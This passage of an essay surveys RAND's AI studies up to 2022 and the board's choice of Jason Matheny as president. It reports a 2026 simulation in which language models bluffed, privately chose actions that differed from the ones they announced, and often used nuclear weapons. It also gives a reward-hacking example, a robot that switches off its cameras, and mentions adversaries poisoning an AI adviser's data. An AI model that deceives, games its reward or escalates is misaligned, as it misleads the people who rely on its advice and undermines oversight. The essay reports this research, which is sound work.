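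Experimental evidence supports the worry about trust. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave people a monitoring task and gave some of them an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

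Using AI for nuclear advice raises two further problems. Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so the system can train only on simulations and exercises, though human advisers have the same handicap. The second problem is that, unlike a navigation app, the system would have an enemy that wants it to fail. The enemy could hack the computers, corrupt the training data, or manipulate what the system observes so that it reaches the wrong conclusion. An enemy that wrongly believed it had done this could be just as dangerous, since it might attack expecting no warning to sound.

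Within days of the paper's release, Lohn and Geist (2018) sounded more doubtful about this case. They wrote in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that reliable AI advice in such conflicts was "still far off in the future", and presented missile tracking as the nearer danger.

### How AI might reduce the risk

Geist and Lohn thought AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war. More reliable early warning could prevent another false alarm like the one in 1983. Better intelligence could make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and countries that felt safer might keep fewer weapons. But this would work only if rivals had similar capabilities and peaceful intentions, and if their confidence in the technology was justified. If only one side had better intelligence, the other would feel more exposed.

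A bolder proposal was to share an AI adviser's algorithm with the enemy, so that each side knew what would provoke the other. The enemy could then do everything short of provoking a response, or look for ways to deceive the system. Geist and Lohn replied that designers should assume the enemy will get the algorithm anyway. One group in Arlington suggested that an AI system could run an arms control agreement by itself, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations.

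Participants in the San Francisco workshop also discussed whether governments could control AI in the way they control nuclear technology, and considered restricting data, skilled people or computing power. Several AI researchers thought the shortage of talent was temporary and that better simulations would make real data less important. But they thought some kind of control over hardware might be possible, because only a few factories made components such as graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI. Many others at the workshop were sceptical. Most of the Arlington group also doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable, and some thought it would take measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. The paper's conclusions don't return to the chip proposal.

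### The forecast in 2026

AI has not reached a plateau, and it now partly has one of the abilities that Geist and Lohn discussed for 2040. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises in which three general-purpose language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The models planned over many turns and often bluffed. They played only against one another, so the experiment doesn't show that they were better than human strategists.

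Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen attack more severe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one.

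This was a small experiment in a game with winners and losers, and a model that plays a ruthless leader may behave differently when it advises a real one. Payne says that such simulations need to be checked against human behaviour. Geist and Lohn worried mostly about advice from a system that was immature or that an enemy had tampered with. The results suggest a danger they barely discussed, that even a capable AI adviser that no enemy has tampered with could be too ready to escalate, or could change its advice sharply when given a deadline. Researchers have begun to test for such tendencies more systematically, as in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

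There is still little evidence from real nuclear forces, and Horowitz writes that it is too early for an empirical judgment about AI and strategic stability. He expects overconfidence to be the main danger when a technology is new, which agrees with the workshops' view that the riskiest period comes just after AI gains a capability. Later, he writes, people may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. He thinks the countries least sure that their weapons would survive an attack are the most likely to take risks with AI.

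The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. These promises are useful, but they mostly rule out giving AI control of the weapons, which leaders had little wish to do. As Geist and Lohn note, American and Soviet officials jealously guarded the decision to launch. In the adviser case, a human is already in control, so a government could keep its promise and still rely on bad advice from a machine.

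Geist has since become more confident that missiles can stay hidden. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, he argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), he thinks total awareness of an enemy's forces is unreachable, because targets can exploit movement, ambiguity and complicated terrain. Lin (2025), in another review, called the book "essential reading". In it, Geist is closer to the Complacents on what AI can find, but he keeps his 2018 view that AI could upset deterrence anyway.

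In September 2026, RAND published a paper on American strategy for superintelligence, a possibility the 2018 paper had set aside. On its web page *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, which features the new paper, RAND notes that a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible.

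## What other AI work did RAND have by 2022, and how did its board choose Jason Matheny?

RAND has studied artificial intelligence for almost as long as the field has existed. In the 1950s its researchers worked on chess-playing computers and on the Logic Theory Machine, an early program that proved logical theorems. Under Rich, most of its AI research was about systems that people were already using or expected to use soon, such as driverless cars, policing software and military drones. Besides the paper on nuclear war, five studies from 2016 to 2020 show how RAND approached the subject.

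### How far must a driverless car drive?

A company can test driverless cars in traffic and count the crashes, but fatal crashes are rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report that RAND funded with gifts and operating income, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles it would take to show that driverless cars do not have a higher death rate.

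Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If a car as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death, then a car that does so is no more dangerous than a human, with 95 percent confidence. For any confidence level *C*, the distance has to satisfy (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, which gives

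*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

The approximation works because *F* is very small. With *C* at 95 percent, −ln(1 − *C*) is about 3, and dividing that by *F*, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015, less than 0.5 percent of that distance.

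This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Most good cars would also fail the test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car twice as safe has only a 22 percent chance. It would be more informative to estimate the death rate itself, or to show that the cars are clearly better than people, but both take far longer:

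| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is no higher than for humans | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate similar to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20 percent lower than for humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

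All these figures assume 95 percent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than people, showing this would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. The calculation is sound, but the times depend on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but a company would probably have that many on the road only if the public were already using them, which is too late for a test before sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) described the resulting dilemma. Releasing imperfect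 cars early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry. Software updates make the problem harder because a new version may have a different death rate, so the old miles may no longer count.

Kalra disclosed that her spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. The result was awkward for Google because it meant the company's test miles proved little about deaths, but it could also help a company that wanted permission to sell cars without such proof. The connection matters less here than it would in a study that relied on judgment, because anyone can check the equations.

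### When software learns from biased records

RAND Ventures also supported a study of algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as who gets credit or how long a convict stays in prison. *An Intelligence in Our Image* (Osoba and Welser 2017) reviewed cases in which such software had gone wrong and added an original simulation. The study came from the Center for Global Risk and Security, which later managed the nuclear paper.

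The simulation had two groups of people who always committed crimes at the same rate, but the police watched one group more closely and so caught more of its offenders. The software used the arrest records to decide where to send police next, so it increased the attention on that group, which led to still more arrests there. With repeated updates, the gap in enforcement widened, and the records came to look like objective evidence for the policy.

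The simulation shows that a reasonable learning rule can have this effect, but not how often it happens in real police departments, where officers also respond to calls from the public and commanders can overrule the software.

Osoba and Welser considered three responses. They thought society could no longer avoid algorithms, because there was too much data to handle without them. They thought publishing the code would help only a little, because modern neural networks are too complex for people to follow. They preferred audits that judge a system by the fairness of its results, much as we judge people by what they do. This is practical advice, but an audit needs a fair standard for comparison. In the policing example, arrest records would be a poor standard because the software had distorted them, so an auditor would need a separate measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

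They also discussed *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A careful statistical study had found that race multiplied the odds of a death sentence in Georgia by 4.3 in otherwise comparable cases. The Supreme Court upheld McCleskey's sentence because the study did not prove that race had caused it. Osoba and Welser concluded that algorithms would need tools for tracing the causes of individual decisions, because an audit of overall results can't identify them.

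### AI in the armed forces

Defense clients commissioned two of the studies. Congress had ordered a study of military AI in its defense legislation for fiscal 2019, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for spreading AI through the department, asked RAND for an independent assessment. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 102 interviews with people in government, industry and universities and on six historical case studies. They also reviewed the department's AI spending in an annex that is not public.

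Tarraf and colleagues judged the department to be "significantly challenged" in every area they examined, including organisation, data and staff. The centre had a mandate to expand the use of AI, but lacked the authority, resources and knowledge of other programmes to do so. They expected AI for office and administrative work to reach wide use first, and most battlefield AI only in the long term. Their eleven recommendations included five-year plans with measurable goals and a testing budget for every AI project.

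The centre, which paid for the study, stood to benefit from the conclusion that it needed more power. The finding on safety is harder to explain by that interest. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where a failure could be dangerous. This resembles the problem of testing driverless cars, but a military has no equivalent of millions of miles of ordinary traffic in which to test a weapon.

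Through Project AIR FORCE, the Air Force paid for *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a study of ethics that drew on interviews with 29 experts and an online survey of about 2,500 Americans. The report divides the risks into ethical ones, such as unclear responsibility for a wrongful killing; operational ones, such as hacking and unreliable software; and strategic ones, such as escalation. RAND delivered it in October 2018, but it was not public until March 2020, when parts of it were already out of date.

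Respondents generally supported military investment in AI, but thought a person should authorise any attack that takes human life. They were more willing to accept autonomous weapons if American forces were losing, especially if the enemy was already using them. Respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, so they were not a random sample of the public.

Morgan and colleagues recommended that the United States stay at the forefront of military AI and usually require a human operator to approve each use of lethal force. But they also wanted some weapons to be capable of full autonomy, so that American forces could match an enemy that used it. This conflicts with their concern that competition could lead countries to deploy AI without enough attention to safety, because preparing to match an enemy gives that enemy a reason to deploy first. They suggested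 talks with China and Russia to reduce that risk, and argued that both governments had their own reasons to want weapons that commanders could control.

A wargame gave some support to the worry about escalation. In RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues examined conventional conflicts in which both people and machines made decisions. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve. The team concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, particularly attempts to calm a conflict. RAND describes the study as exploratory in a summary that does not name a sponsor, and one wargame cannot show how likely such escalation is.

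### Loss of control, and Rich's silence on AI

None of these studies focused mainly on the loss of control over advanced AI, in which a system becomes so capable that people can no longer correct or stop it. Osoba and Welser came closest to the technical problem in a short passage on "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Their example, based on the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and so switches off its cameras. They were explaining how algorithms can go wrong, and did not consider what would happen if the system were much more capable.

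Morgan and colleagues warned that an arms race could threaten people's ability to control military AI. They saw the danger as governments handing over decisions too quickly, and their remedy was to keep an operator in charge and build in a reliable override. That remedy assumes the override will work, which people who worry about advanced AI doubt. Together with the nuclear paper, which set superintelligence aside, these studies suggest that RAND took AI seriously as a source of accidents, injustice and war, but had done little on loss of control.

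Rich himself seems to have said little about AI in public. Neither his signed introduction to RAND's *Year in Review 2018* (2018) nor its descriptions of about 20 projects mention it, although the nuclear paper had appeared that April. The review mainly covered work that had already affected policy, so a new paper about 2040 was an unlikely choice, but AI is also missing from its section on research that might have an impact in 2019. RAND's later biography of Rich and the announcement of his retirement don't mention AI either. RAND lists 67 publications under his name, so he may have discussed it somewhere. He did launch Security 2040, the initiative behind the nuclear paper, which suggests he thought the subject was worth RAND's money even if he left it to others to discuss.

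### The search for a successor

RAND announced on 26 October 2021 that Rich, then 68, would retire the following year. He said he had always wanted the next president to start at a time of "organizational strength and opportunity", and he agreed to stay until a successor was in place. The search began immediately. Michael Leiter, who chaired RAND's board and had directed the National Counterterrorism Center, led the search committee, and an executive search firm supported it.

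That December, Rich told the Los Angeles Business Journal that partisanship and distrust of facts threatened RAND. The same concern had led him to write *Truth Decay*.

On 7 June 2022, RAND named Jason Matheny as its sixth president and chief executive, starting on 5 July. According to RAND (2022), the committee had consulted staff, managers, clients, grantmakers and donors about the kind of leader RAND needed. It then reviewed "nearly 200 potential leaders" and narrowed the field by comparing their past performance and their plans for RAND. Two months later, RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) gave the figure as "more than 200 candidates", probably because of loose rounding. A number that large may include people whom the committee or the search firm considered but who never applied, so we can't tell from it how many seriously competed for the job.

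### Who Matheny was

Unlike Rich, who had spent his whole career at RAND, Matheny came from outside. He had trained in public health and economics and was working on HIV prevention in India when he learned that scientists had made the polio virus from scratch. He began to study the risks of biotechnology and contacted Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall invited him to Washington and introduced him to national security work.

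Matheny later joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, to improve the detection of biological weapons. He also oversaw a forecasting experiment there in which tens of thousands of people tried to predict world events, and he became the agency's director in 2015.

At IARPA, Matheny pressed for more attention to the dangers of badly designed AI, according to a 2023 interview reposted by OAIMA, an industry association. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government. RAND researchers submitted essays to the commission when it asked for ideas in 2019 (RAND, 2020), so Matheny may have seen some of RAND's AI work before he was a candidate to lead RAND. After his appointment to the commission, he founded the Center for Security and Emerging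 Technology at Georgetown University, a think tank that studies AI and other new technologies. From 2021 he led White House policy on technology and national security.

In August 2022 Matheny named three priorities for RAND: making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster and preventing Truth Decay. As an example of a technological danger, he said that a new virus cost about $100,000 to make, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the attacker. He also wanted RAND to develop expertise on China like the expertise it once had on the Soviet Union. He kept Rich's main cause, Truth Decay, which he called one of the "true existential risks", and added concerns of his own. He hoped history would remember him for reducing the risk of human extinction, even by a tiny fraction of a percent.

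### Did the board want a turn to AI?

Leiter praised Matheny's vision, intellectual leadership, research experience and "innovative mindset", and said that he had long used and respected RAND's research. The announcement mentioned AI only in the name of the commission on which Matheny had served, and the board did not say that AI was a reason for choosing him.

The board knew, though, that Matheny had founded a think tank devoted to emerging technology, and it had asked candidates about their plans for RAND. Trustees who wanted RAND to stay away from the field would hardly have picked him. The trustees probably expected technology to become more important, and may have chosen him partly for that reason. But he had other qualifications that would have appealed to any committee. He had run a large government research agency and knew the national security officials who provided much of RAND's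 income. Biosecurity had also been central to his career, and the board chose him during a pandemic.

The timing also makes it less certain that the board chose Matheny to turn RAND toward AI. RAND named him almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI had much less public attention, so hindsight could exaggerate its role in the choice. A job description or the committee's notes would be much better evidence than the announcement. Leiter and another trustee, Teresa Wynn Roseborough, spoke about the selection at an event for RAND supporters that October, but the notice from RAND (2022) does not record what they said.

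RAND's AI work changed under Matheny. In 2024, according to RAND's *Looking Back on the Big Policy Stories of 2024* (2024), its researchers wrote a guide to protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and several leading AI companies used it in their own frameworks. They also studied AI governance, the combination of machine learning with gene editing, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. RAND's fundraising campaign later included a page titled *We must govern emerging technologies and guard against existential risks*, which names AI first among the technologies it discusses. The campaign began under Rich, but the undated page probably dates from Matheny's time, because it contains a phrase he used in August 2022, "especially fragile moment". RAND's earlier studies were mainly about how governments and armies should use AI, but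 by 2024 it was also advising the companies that built the most advanced models on how to secure them.
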